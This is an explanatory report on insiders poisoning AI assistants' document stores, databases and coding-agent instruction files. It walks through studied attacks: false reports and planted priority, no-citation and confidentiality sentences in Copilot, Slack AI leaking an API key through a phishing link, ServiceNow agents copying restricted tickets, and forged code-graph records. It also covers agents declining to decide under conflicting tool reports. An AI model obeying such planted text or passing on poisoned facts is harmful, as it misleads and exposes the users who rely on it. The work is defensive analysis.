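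Few employees could carry out POISONCRAFT as designed. It lets the attacker plant texts equal to 0.5% of the store, or about 13,400 texts for Natural Questions, and it requires access to the embedding model's internal parameters. When Shao and colleagues tuned texts on one embedding model and tried them on three OpenAI models, the texts appeared among the top 50 results for only 3% to 5% of questions, compared with 69% on the original model. The attacker also knows more about the likely questions than it seems, because the sample questions are a random fifth of the dataset that supplies the test questions.

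### When an agent acts on what it reads

Trivia questions are a poor test of whether a poisoned entry can cause a bad decision. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied AI agents that look for exploitable flaws in software and consult security researchers' write-ups as they work. The agents' store held 8,651 write-ups, plus a false one, written in 30 to 60 minutes, about the flaw in question. The attack counted as successful if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in the false write-up. Some agents dismissed a real flaw because the write-up claimed that a protection blocked it. Others pursued a method of attack that could not work.

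Whether an agent believed a claim depended largely on whether it could check it. Agents rejected claims that contradicted the code they could read. When the code didn't settle the matter, a model's own knowledge was sometimes enough for it to reject the claim. For example, an earlier model accepted a false claim about the database software Redis, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing details of how Redis works. Agents had the most trouble rejecting claims about how an outside component behaves while running, because they had neither the component's code nor any knowledge of it.

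Tests with real vulnerabilities followed the same pattern. Opus 4.6 rejected the false write-up for all three famous, well-documented flaws but accepted it for seven of eight that became public after its training data ended. In many of the failed attacks, the agent had retrieved and read the false write-up but rejected it.

These results are strong evidence that one entry can redirect an agent, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen. In some tests, Park and colleagues removed correct write-ups from the store so that the false one had no competition. They also categorized claims partly by whether agents had accepted them, so the finding that agents always accept uncheckable claims is partly true by definition. None of the agents tried to check the exact software version or run a test, which a more careful agent could do.

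If the wiki is the agent's only source for the refund limit, the agent can't check Dan's figure. If it can also look up the limit in the finance system, his edit should be much less likely to mislead it, provided that the agent does so and trusts the finance system over the wiki. In the support-ticket test by Sadon and colleagues, most models believed the chat messages even though they had the official record available.

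### What an insider has that these attackers lack

Zhang and colleagues point out that studies of poisoned stores usually assume the attacker has write access, and call this assumption "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". But Dan already has write access, as well as other advantages that the attackers in these experiments mostly lack. Researchers have measured only some of those advantages.

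Xu and colleagues divide attacks into those on known questions and those on unknown future questions or records, with 31 of 64 papers in the second group. Dan falls between the two, since he knows that Maria will ask about refund limits but not how she will word the question. Two studies that tested rewording as a defence also show how much the exact wording matters. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question after they had planted their five texts, and success fell from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79%. With a single planted text and GPT-5.2, Zhurekbay and colleagues found even smaller changes, from 55% to 50%, 66% to 67% and 40% to 34%. An attacker who knows the topic therefore does nearly as well as one who knows the exact wording.

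Dan may not need to paste in a question. False passages without one still succeeded in 69%, 100% and 57% of cases in the five-text experiments. If he does include a question, it will look normal on a help page that uses questions as headings. Knowing the company's abbreviations and product names should help him further, but that is an inference, as none of these experiments used a company's internal vocabulary.

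Dan can also edit pages that the assistant already retrieves. In the closest measurement, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words, including an invented name, to the end of full Reddit threads. The addition made up less than 4% of the text that the agents retrieved, but when they retrieved an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the name. This result may not carry over to Dan's case, because the agents used GPT-4o-mini on public web pages and recommending an unknown restaurant is a smaller mistake than paying out 2,000 euros.

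Changing the figure itself should work better than adding text, because it removes the correct answer from the page. If no other page gives the correct limit, the model sees only the false one. That resembles the condition in which all five retrieved texts were false and the basic attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, but Dan needs only one edit instead of five suspiciously similar pages. This is also an inference, because the experiments on Wikipedia and web datasets added false texts and left the honest ones in place.

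Dan can also test his page by asking the assistant about refunds, then revise the page if the assistant doesn't repeat his figure. Zou et al. and Zhurekbay et al. both assume an attacker who cannot query the assistant. If each version of the page has a 40% chance of working, and five versions succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The true figure would be lower, because versions of the same lie tend to fail for the same reasons.

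How much rehearsal helps in practice is uncertain. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker tests each passage on a separate model. One attempt was enough for a high success rate, and going beyond ten added little. Dan would learn more by testing on the real assistant, because he would also see whether the software retrieves his page. But his results may differ from Maria's. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, takes a user's close colleagues into account when it searches.

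An insider's most important advantage is probably the ability to lie about facts the model didn't learn in training, such as an internal refund limit, a supplier's bank details or last week's change to a procedure. The question-answering experiments used public facts, which a model may have learned in training and may repeat even when a planted text contradicts them. The results with recent vulnerabilities and with claims that a fact is out of date both suggest that models are easier to fool when their training doesn't contradict the lie, so the one-text rates may well be too low for private company facts. None of these studies tested this directly by planting the same kind of falsehood about public and private facts in one store and comparing the results.

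## What a planted document does to a workplace assistant

Models don't learn a company's private sales figures in training. In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues invented a company that sells fleece jackets, stored its reports in SharePoint with false sales figures among them, and asked Microsoft 365 Copilot about them.

In their example, a regional sales manager named Alice writes the fourth-quarter report. Revenue was $11.1 million in the north of her region, $14.1 million in the west and $25.3 million in the south, all up on the previous quarter, so the company plans to expand. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales before he makes decisions. Eve, a saleswoman who works under Alice, wants the company to pull out of the region but has no say in Bob's decisions. She can, however, save a file and share it with Alice and Bob.

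### A false report on its own

Eve first tried a forgery. She gave her report almost the same title as Alice's, but listed revenue of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million, described all three figures as falling, and wrote that the company was closing its sales operations there. Copilot found both reports and described them to Bob, with a link to each. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a failed attack, because Bob would see the contradiction and Eve's name was on one of the files.

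This seems to conflict with the trivia experiments, in which one false text among four accurate ones succeeded about half the time. Part of the difference is due to scoring, since Copilot's reply to Bob would have counted as a success in those experiments.

The printed reply also combines Alice's revenue with Eve's trends. It lists northern sales as $11.1 million and "down by 65%", a combination that appears in neither report. Either Copilot blended the two files or someone made a mistake when writing up the example, so the exact wording of the printed replies is weak evidence.

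### Text that claims priority

Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all other documents and that nothing else should be cited. Copilot gave Bob only her version and never mentioned Alice's report. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle and end of the file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues list several wordings, including the claim that all other information was out of date. GPT-5.5 accepted most claims of that kind in the later trivia tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues.

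Eve plants both a falsehood and an instruction in her file. She needs the instruction because she cannot remove Alice's report. Dan can edit the refund page itself, so he may not need an instruction.

Eve's added sentence can work for any question that causes Copilot to retrieve the file, while PoisonedRAG needs a new passage for each question. An employee with no technical training could write Eve's sentence in a minute.

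### Missing sources, refusals and copies

Bob could still follow the link and find Eve's name. To prevent this, Eve added a request that Copilot not cite her report, supposedly for privacy reasons, and Copilot gave the false answer without a source. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that such an answer may look more credible because it seems to come from Copilot's general knowledge. They did not test this on people, and a careful director might just as easily distrust sales figures that have no source.

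In another version, Eve labelled her report confidential and forbade sharing it. Copilot then refused to answer, citing security policy, although Alice's report had no such label. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that the model applied the label to everything in the prompt. Such a report lets a junior employee block answers on a whole topic. But a refusal is much easier to notice than a false figure, and Bob can still look for Alice's report by hand.

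The false figures can also outlast Eve's report if Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document and shares it. Even after Eve deletes the report, the next person who asks about jacket sales may get an answer based on Bob's document. Bob probably hasn't copied the sentence that claimed priority, so Copilot might again show both versions, as it did with the plain forgery, but with the sales director's name now on the false one.

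RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested one such combination, in which the attacker deleted the file after the main attack, and reported that it worked. They did not measure how many documents or people a false figure reaches.

### How soon it works and how long it lasts

To measure how quickly the attacks took effect, the researchers filled SharePoint with 100 to 500 genuine documents on a topic, generated from the HotpotQA dataset, and added malicious ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. They then repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed. The table gives the delay in seconds for the smallest and largest collections.

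| Effect on Copilot | 100 genuine, 1 planted | 100 genuine, 10 planted | 500 genuine, 5 planted | 500 genuine, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores other documents | 74 | 84 | 336 | 406 |
| Stops citing sources | 213 | 262 | 623 | 687 |
| Refuses to answer | 284 | 374 | 672 | 712 |

With five times as many genuine documents, the main attack took nearly five times as long, while the other two effects, missing citations and refusals, took roughly two to three times as long. Planting more false documents also slowed the attacks. Once the main attack was working, the other two effects appeared much sooner, after 38 to 107 seconds for missing citations and 57 to 138 seconds for refusals. The main attack also took longer when the attacker could open fewer of the genuine documents. With 500 of them, it took 336 seconds if the attacker could open all of them and 587 seconds if only half.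 RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not explain why.

They attribute the delays to indexing. Microsoft's documentation gives a daily schedule for indexing new shared files, and a June 2024 reply in *Copilot Semantic Index Data Refresh*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, quotes the same schedule. Yet Eve's file took effect within minutes. Copilot also uses ordinary keyword search, which may find new files sooner, though this is a guess. In any case, a company that reviews new files once a day would be too late to stop the first false answers.

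Copilot also kept using the malicious document's contents in answers for an average of 42.4 seconds after the attacker deleted it, with a link that led nowhere. When the attacker kept the file but removed the false text, the effect lasted 74.4 seconds. These delays are too short to help much in hiding an attack, since Bob would have to ask his question within about a minute of the deletion. Microsoft gives indexing times for new and changed files but not for deleted ones, so today's delay could be shorter or longer.

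Another problem with the deletion example is that its printed forged report has no sentence claiming priority, yet Copilot's printed reply gives only falling sales. The reply again attaches this claim to Alice's revenue figures and leaves out her account of rising sales. A similar forgery failed in the first experiment because Copilot showed both versions. The reply in the deletion example also names Alice as the author of the false report, although its dead link points to Eve's file. RoyChowdhury and colleagues list blaming another employee as one of the attack's effects but give no figure for how often it happens.

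Copilot can also leak a confidential file that someone shared by mistake and quickly deleted, because its outdated index may still hold the contents. In the timing tests, information from a deleted genuine document remained available for about 164 seconds.

A similar delay affected permissions on material that Copilot reads from other companies' software. According to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM503570* (2025), Copilot updated the permissions for most of these connections only about once a day. More frequent updates became generally available in July 2026. Until then, a person who had lost access to a file in such a system might still have received answers based on it for several hours.

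All these measurements are of time. The 74-second delay, for example, is how long the answer took to change when the attack worked. None of them measure how often the attack works, so they cannot be compared with PoisonedRAG's success rates. They also come from a 2024 product whose models and filters have since changed.

Symmetry Systems, a security company, claimed that the attack affects all major RAG systems. Its chief executive, Mohit Tiwari, co-wrote the study. The project's website reports the same problem in systems built on LLaMA, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but all the published measurements come from Copilot.

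### What Microsoft has changed

According to Symmetry Systems, Microsoft contacted RoyChowdhury and colleagues after they presented the attack at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Symmetry Systems does not mention a specific fix, but Microsoft has since described or introduced several defences relevant to the attack.

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text and tells the model not to obey anything in it. The marking can be, for instance, a special character between the words. A separate detector, Prompt Shields, looks for planted instructions. Microsoft calls both defences probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. Copilot ignores instructions in company files if it detects them. Microsoft has also connected Copilot to its Defender security software, because security teams previously could not see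 these attempts.

These defences should make Eve's added sentence less likely to work, but they do nothing about her false numbers. A claim that other reports are out of date is a difficult case because it is a statement rather than a command, and many honest documents make the same claim. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also point out that some files contain instructions the model should follow, such as a guide to summarizing sales reports, so a ban on obeying retrieved text would make the assistant less useful.

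Microsoft treats a planted instruction as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stealing data or taking an action the user did not intend. Its severity guide rates such attacks "critical" if the victim does not have to click anything and "important" if the victim does. The guide lists manipulation of the assistant's output separately. Eve's main attack steals nothing and takes no action, so it may well fall outside this definition, even though closing a profitable sales region could cost a company more than many data leaks.

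The change most relevant to Eve's method came in May 2026, when Microsoft's *MC1310687* (2026), a notice to administrators, introduced Authoritative Sites. An administrator marks a SharePoint site as trusted, and Copilot then gives its content priority and labels it for users. This priority depends on an administrator's decision instead of a claim that anyone can type into a file. If a company marks the site that holds Alice's reports, Copilot gives them priority over a forgery that Eve saves elsewhere. Copilot may still retrieve the forgery, however, and the model may still follow its instructions.

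The feature is off by default. Microsoft allows up to 100 trusted sites, applies the setting only to whole sites and warns that a change can take 72 hours to appear. Marking a site as trusted does not change who can edit it. If the company's refund page were on a trusted site, Copilot would give Dan's false limit priority and an official label, which would make it more convincing.

### Controls aimed at outsiders

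Other recent controls concern attackers who have no account and must get their text into the company another way. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot retrieved it when the recipient later asked about a related topic. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker got past Microsoft's detector by addressing the instructions to the recipient instead of the AI. Another attack, SearchLeak, used specially made links to steal emails and authentication codes. The security company Varonis discovered it and Microsoft patched it, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

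By July 2026, Microsoft was previewing a rule that stops Copilot from using email sent from outside the company. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also covers old messages, so the same question may get a different answer once the rule is on. Microsoft plans a general release in late January 2027. Microsoft's *MC1422060* describes a separate filter that quarantines emails containing planted instructions and is on by default for eligible customers.

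Neither control would stop Eve, because her file comes from a colleague's account and is stored in SharePoint. With the email rule on, Copilot still uses SharePoint, OneDrive and internal mail, which Microsoft calls "trusted internal Microsoft 365 data sources". Office 365 for IT Pros points out that colleagues' emails can be misleading too, but assumes for the sake of discussion that they are always accurate.

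### A public post that exposed a private key

Eve's forgery changes what Bob believes. An insider can also use a colleague's assistant to reach data the insider isn't allowed to open. As Microsoft points out, Copilot's permission rule limits the damage, because the attacker can reach only what the person using Copilot can reach. But if an executive's assistant reads a file planted by a junior employee, the attack can reach everything the executive is allowed to open, which is far more than the junior employee is.

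PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrated this difference in August 2024 with Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. Slack AI can draw on a user's private channels and on every public channel, even those the user hasn't joined. The attacker, who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. A developer had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel that the attacker could not open.

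When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the message containing the key and the attacker's message, and it followed the attacker's instructions. It displayed a false error message with a link for logging in again, and the link's address contained the key. If the developer clicked the link, the attacker could read the key in the logs of the website it led to.

Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel as its source, and the attacker's post was not on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, which added a phishing link to a summary of a manager's messages, the assistant did cite the attacker's channel. Unlike Eve, the attacker had not asked Slack AI to hide the source in either case. The citations were unreliable, so an employee who checked them could still miss the attack.

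PromptArmor told Slack about the problem on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search public messages was "intended behavior". Slack was right about who could read the attacker's post, but it didn't address the ability of a public post to control an answer containing private information.

PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required an existing account in the same workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. SC Media also described it as an insider attack. Slack AI had gained the ability to read uploaded files that August, so an outsider might have been able to attack by hiding instructions in a PDF that an employee then uploaded without noticing them.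 PromptArmor had not tested this.

### A ticket that used an administrator's powers

An insider can do more with an agent that can change records. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage IT support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can read and update those tickets. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. Costello planted instructions in one ticket's description for any agent that read it.

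An administrator then used an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent could only read and summarize tickets, so it passed the planted task to a second agent that could change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an address outside the company.

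This closely resembles the case of Hardy's compiler. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the ticket. The second agent had permission to do everything it did, but it was acting on a request from someone who lacked that permission.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI. By default, agents published in the same place join one team and can find one another. He recommends separating them into smaller teams and requiring a person to approve any tool that changes records or sends email.

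AppOmni sells software for monitoring such agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. AppOmni and PromptArmor both show that an attack can work, but neither reports how often the attack fails.

Human approval would probably have stopped the ServiceNow attack, which worked only because the tools could act without it. An administrator who had asked the agent to categorize a ticket would have seen a request to copy text from a different ticket and had good reason to refuse. In the Slack attack, the developer had to click the link, but it looked like a routine request to log in again. Approval would help Bob even less, because he believes Eve's figures. Microsoft requires a user to request or approve an email before Copilot sends it, but if Bob asks Copilot to tell the regional staff that their office is closing, he will approve the message.

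## False facts in databases that agents query

Eve had to tell Copilot to ignore Alice's report because Copilot had found both versions. In a database, there is often no other record to contradict a false one. If a table has only one row for the refund limit, Maria's agent uses whatever number is in that row. Dan can change the number without giving the agent any instructions, and the agent then applies the company's refund rules correctly but with a false limit.

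Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues named this kind of attack oracle poisoning, because the agent treats the database as an oracle whose answers need no checking. They tried it on a code database, a graph with about 42 million nodes. Each node represents one thing, such as a function (a named piece of a program), and links between nodes record facts such as which function calls which.

### The invented sanitizer

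The main attack concerned SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. One protection is a sanitizer, a function that removes such commands or makes them harmless. To check for one, an agent can follow the calls in the graph from the function that receives the user's input to the function that queries the database.

The researchers added three nodes to the graph (a function that receives requests, a sanitizer and a function that queries the database) and linked them in that order. The sanitizer did not exist in the real code. Before the change, the agent found no matching records and replied that it could not confirm that the program cleaned its input. Afterwards, it followed the links, found the sanitizer and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

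Three nodes are 0.000007% of the graph, but an agent reads only the records that match its query, and here those were the false ones. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the function that receives requests was also new to the graph, and the agent had no genuine records about it that might have contradicted the false ones.

Another attack added a fake version, numbered 99.0.1, of a real software package. When asked for the latest version, an agent recommended the fake one and gave a download address that the attacker controlled. A third attack made an agent report that the company was monitoring its security events, when the records directed those events to the attacker.

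In the attack closest to Dan's, the researchers changed the properties of an existing function instead of adding nodes. The new properties falsely stated that the function's database queries were safe, that it met a recognized security standard and that the security team had reviewed it. When the researchers pasted these properties into a prompt, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the false information in all 89 valid trials.

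### Nine models and a direct question

In the main experiment, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying the graph. They asked each model whether SQL injection was mitigated in a named function, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. The model called the tool, received the three false records and wrote its answer. They ran 30 trials per model. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the invented sanitizer. The models also accepted the fake package in all 270 of its trials.

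The main experiment used a simulated tool that returned the same three records for every query, so the models could not explore the graph. This could have inflated the result, but the researchers repeated the experiment with a live database and got almost the same rates, with eight models again accepting the sanitizer every time.

The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main experiment, raters first marked six of its 30 answers as "mixed". The researchers later counted them as acceptances because each was a yes followed by caveats. Without that change, the model's rate is 80% in both versions of the experiment. The change seems fair, since an engineer who reads "yes" followed by general recommendations will probably move on. But the published table on attacker skill lists this model at 100% under "strict" scoring, which is inconsistent with the 80% rate.

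The form of the question matters far more. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security in general, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These lower rates don't necessarily mean that the models spotted the forgery, because an open question invites a discussion with reservations. A discussion that mentions a sanitizer can still mislead its reader. The researchers argue that direct questions are the most common kind, though they give no usage data. Maria's question about the refund limit is direct, and an agent that issues refunds also has to decide one way or the other whether to pay.

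Some falsehoods usually failed to mislead models, even with a direct question. When false records presented dangerous code, such as passwords written into the program, as the company's standard practice, three models accepted it in only 0% to 20% of trials. Models learn in training that such code is bad practice, but they would not have the same reason to reject a refund limit of 2,000 euros.

The study did not test the same records on human security analysts, who might well have believed them too. If analysts would believe them, the attack would be just as harmful, but a company could not protect itself by handing the agent's job back to a person who uses the same database.

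### How much skill the attacker needs

The researchers also varied how convincing the false records were. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model accepted the sanitizer from the tool.

| False records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious function names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasonable names, but a visible mistake such as a wrong file extension | 32 | 30 | 15 |
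| Correct naming style and a reference to a security standard | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with invented reviews and security tests | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models look for signs of forgery, but only superficial ones. An outsider might get the naming style wrong, but an insider can copy it from neighbouring records or avoid the problem by editing an existing record.

### Pasted text and tool results

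GPT-5.1 accepted the sanitizer in all 30 trials when a tool returned the graph's records, but in none of 30 when the researchers pasted the records into the prompt as text. A company that tested this model by pasting in false records would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

The reason is less clear than it appears from the numbers. In another set of pasted-text trials, the researchers put a test label in front of the function names, and GPT-5.1 accepted the sanitizer 100% of the time, even though one would expect the word "test" to make a record less believable. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe the label as a mild cue for scepticism in two other models, but their own figures show that those models also accepted the labelled records slightly more often.

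Tool results do not always get more trust than user messages. A separate experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each of 16 combinations of message type, format and prompt. The model accepted the false records every time they came in the user's message. Acceptance fell below 100% only when a tool returned the records as plain text, and it was 40% in one such combination.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) compared how often six models repeated false information from tools and from users. The models repeated 40.2% of wrong calculations that came from a code-execution tool, but only 1.8% of those that the user supplied. For false web search results, the corresponding rates were 75.4% and 77.4%. The effect evidently depends on the model and the kind of tool, so the only reliable way to test an agent is with the connection it will use in deployment.

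### When the agent must find the false record

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote false facts or rules into business databases, in places such as column descriptions and analysts' notes. They then gave agents ordinary analysis tasks. The agents had to come across the false entries on their own, whereas in the sanitizer experiment the tool supplied the false records to the model. An attack counted as successful if the agent's figure came within 10% of the one the attacker wanted.

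Across 25 attempts per system, the success rate ranged from 0% to 40% on four open-source agents and was 24% on Databricks Genie and 8% on Google's BigQuery agent. Many attempts failed because the agent never read the field containing the false fact. One open-source agent also often failed to connect to the database, which explains its 0% success rate.

These rates are much lower than 100%, but they are for a weaker attack than Dan's. An agent can work out last quarter's sales without reading the notes beside the table, but it has to read the refund limit to answer a question about it. Changing the value a query must return should therefore work much more often than adding a misleading note, though Wang and colleagues did not compare the two.

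An agent's own knowledge offers only modest protection once it has retrieved the false value. Yang and colleagues replaced the correct answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones, and 14 models repeated the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases on average. The rate was still 56.4% on questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. In a smaller test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) repeated about half of the false answers. The rate was highest for facts that change quickly, which suggests that agents are especially likely to repeat false values for company records such as prices and limits.

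The models repeated absurd values less often. They gave false answers unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor, in 12.6% of cases. Dan would therefore probably have a better chance of fooling the agent if he raised the limit to 2,000 euros than to 2 million.

An agent's reasoning may mention a conflict that its answer to the user leaves out. Two Qwen models showed their full reasoning, which mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs where they reported a false calculation. In most of those runs, the reasoning also included the correct value. But across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a falsehood warned the user.

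### Telling the agent to be suspicious

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack. The simplest was a warning in the system prompt, which told the model to verify every tool response independently or to treat all outside data as possibly compromised. It had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the warning in their reasoning and then accepted the false records. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran with the warning.

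Telling models to recheck results, or labelling results as unreliable, probably helps in some cases. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results by using their tools again, the share of false search answers the models repeated fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the share of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. When the tools were right, the models did about as well as before. Labelling search results as having low reliability cut the share of false search answers repeated to 70.3%. Even with these improvements, an organization would still get the wrong answer from a poisoned search result most of the time.

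In a second defence, the researchers let the model answer, then asked it to review its answer critically and consider whether any data could be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the poisoned records in 100% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. But each model rejected clean records at exactly the same rate, so the review did not help distinguish poisoned records from clean ones.

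A more specific question worked much better. When the researchers named the sanitizer and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it, the three models reversed their answers in 96.7% to 100% of trials with the real tool. But someone has to suspect the right record already to ask that question. The published results also give no false alarm rate for this version, so the same question might make a model reject a genuine sanitizer.

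### Showing the record's history

The third defence gave the model two snapshots of the graph, from before and after the attack. The earlier snapshot lacked the invented sanitizer, so the agents flagged the function as a recent and suspicious addition.

Three models saw that a function's record had changed from no review to a passed review, and they still accepted the new version in 88 of 89 valid trials. They treated the change as normal progress, which it usually is. Similarly, a history showing that the refund limit rose from 200 to 2,000 euros in June would look like a policy decision, but the agent would have no evidence that someone with the authority to raise the limit had done so.

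Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest looking for that evidence in a linked system. If the graph records that somebody made a function safe, the code repository should contain a matching change, and its absence should trigger an alarm. They have not tested this, and it would fail wherever people routinely change a policy without leaving a trace elsewhere.

### Adding a source that contradicts the record

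Of the defences that relied on the model's judgment, the most promising was a second tool that searched the source code and reported that the sanitizer did not exist. In ten trials each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply accepted the graph's claim that it did. GPT-5-mini accepted the claim in two of eight valid trials. With the graph alone, all three models had accepted it every time. Most often, the models given both tools pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation, which is what a company would want.

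The second source has to contradict the first, because the absence of a record in one system is weak evidence against a positive statement in another. In an earlier test, the agent could also search the company's work items, the tickets that record planned and finished tasks, and found nothing about a sanitizer. It kept its conclusion, reasoning that "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

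The second source must also be out of the attacker's reach. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis tools returned but left the underlying tables correct. Success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software running the agent. In a smaller experiment, they ran each of 24 tasks twice, corrupting the first result and then letting the agent look again. When the second look returned correct data, agents that started afresh found the right answer in 48 of 48 attempts, and agents that reviewed their earlier work found it in 47 of 48. When the second look was also corrupted, both groups scored 0 of 48.

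In much of that study, the corruption affected only one tool result, so an agent could recover by retrying. But Dan's edit stays in the database, so an agent that repeats the query will get the same figure of 2,000 euros.

Two stores can look independent when one was built from the other. Some companies use software to build a graph from their documents, so a person who can edit the documents can corrupt the graph without having write access to it. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks of this kind. In the first, small edits to the source text steered specific answers with a success rate above 93%. In the second, changing less than 0.05% of the text reduced the accuracy of the system's answers from 95% to 50%. Checking such a graph against its source documents would confirm the false information.

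### Choosing between sources that disagree

An agent that finds a contradiction between sources may choose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues planted documents that contradicted correct information in a database, for example by claiming that all revenue figures needed multiplying by 1.5. Databricks Genie gave the attacker's answer in 80% of attempts and BigQuery's agent in 84%. In one open-source agent, the rate was 52% with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 8% to 12% with three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So even if the finance database has the right limit and Dan can edit only the wiki, some agents will follow the wiki. A company can prevent this by stating in advance which source decides which question.

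Ignoring a doubtful source helps only if the agent has something better to fall back on. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on questions that required several searches and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the right answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct search results, 52.7 with no results and 2.8 when every search returned misleading text. It would have done far better to ignore the misleading results and rely on its training. Maria's agent has no such fallback for the refund limit, so if it distrusts the only record, it should stop and ask someone.

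Agents can also cause problems by declining to decide. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) tested small open models that judged network traffic from the reports of four detection tools. When one tool gave false reports, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 50% and 72%, mostly because the models declined to decide. Even with no falsified reports, one model declined to decide in 63% of cases where the tools disagreed, although a simple statistical rule got at least 99% of those cases right. An insider who cannot get a false answer accepted may still be able to overload staff with cases to review.

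Zhang then added a check based on the raw traffic data, which the false reports could not affect. With three of the four tools corrupted, accuracy rose from at most 8% to between 84% and 88%. But when Zhang introduced errors into the data behind the check, they carried through to the system's results. A refund agent could similarly check the limit against the finance system, but anyone able to edit the limit there could still mislead the agent.

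### Closing the connection

The remaining defence is to make the agents' connection to the code graph read-only. The attackers changed records through the same tools that let agents read the graph, and nobody can change a record through a connection that allows only reading. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend this as the first step because it usually takes one change to the settings and causes no false alarms. Because the connection itself blocks the changes, the defence does not need to be tested with different models.

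Giving the agent a read-only connection prevents only changes made through the agent. People who maintain the database can still edit it directly, and the software that loads new records can still bring in false ones. If Dan's job includes updating the refund table, his edit stays in place even when the agent's connection is read-only.

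## Code repositories and the files that instruct coding agents

Dan can change a row in the refund table on his own, but he usually needs someone else to review a change to a code repository. A programmer proposes an edit in a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and one of them merges it into the main copy that the whole team works from. This makes a repository harder to poison than a wiki, but a malicious edit that gets through has more influence on coding agents, because they are supposed to follow the instructions in some of the files.

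Suppose Dan moves to the team that writes the refund software. In a pull request that mostly fixes something else, he adds a line to the instruction file so that agents leave out a certain check on payments. A colleague merges it. Every developer who then updates their copy of the project gets the line, and their agents load it at the start of each session. The software retrieved Dan's wiki page only if it resembled Maria's question, but an agent loads an instruction file whatever the developer asks for. If someone deletes the line a month later, the code agents wrote without the check is still in the product.

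### What a coding agent reads

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the agent's starting prompt as

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The vendor's system prompt comes first, then the skills and rules, then the developer's request.

A skill is a folder of reusable instructions for one kind of task, built around a file named SKILL.md and sometimes including scripts. When Zhu and colleagues gathered 480 skills from well-known repositories, 373 came from a single project. A poisoned edit to a project that popular could reach many teams that have never heard of the person who made it.

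Zarzycki found 2,388 repositories with both common instruction files, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of them, CLAUDE.md simply refers the agent to AGENTS.md, so an attacker would edit AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code has also supported AGENTS.md directly since September 18, 2026.

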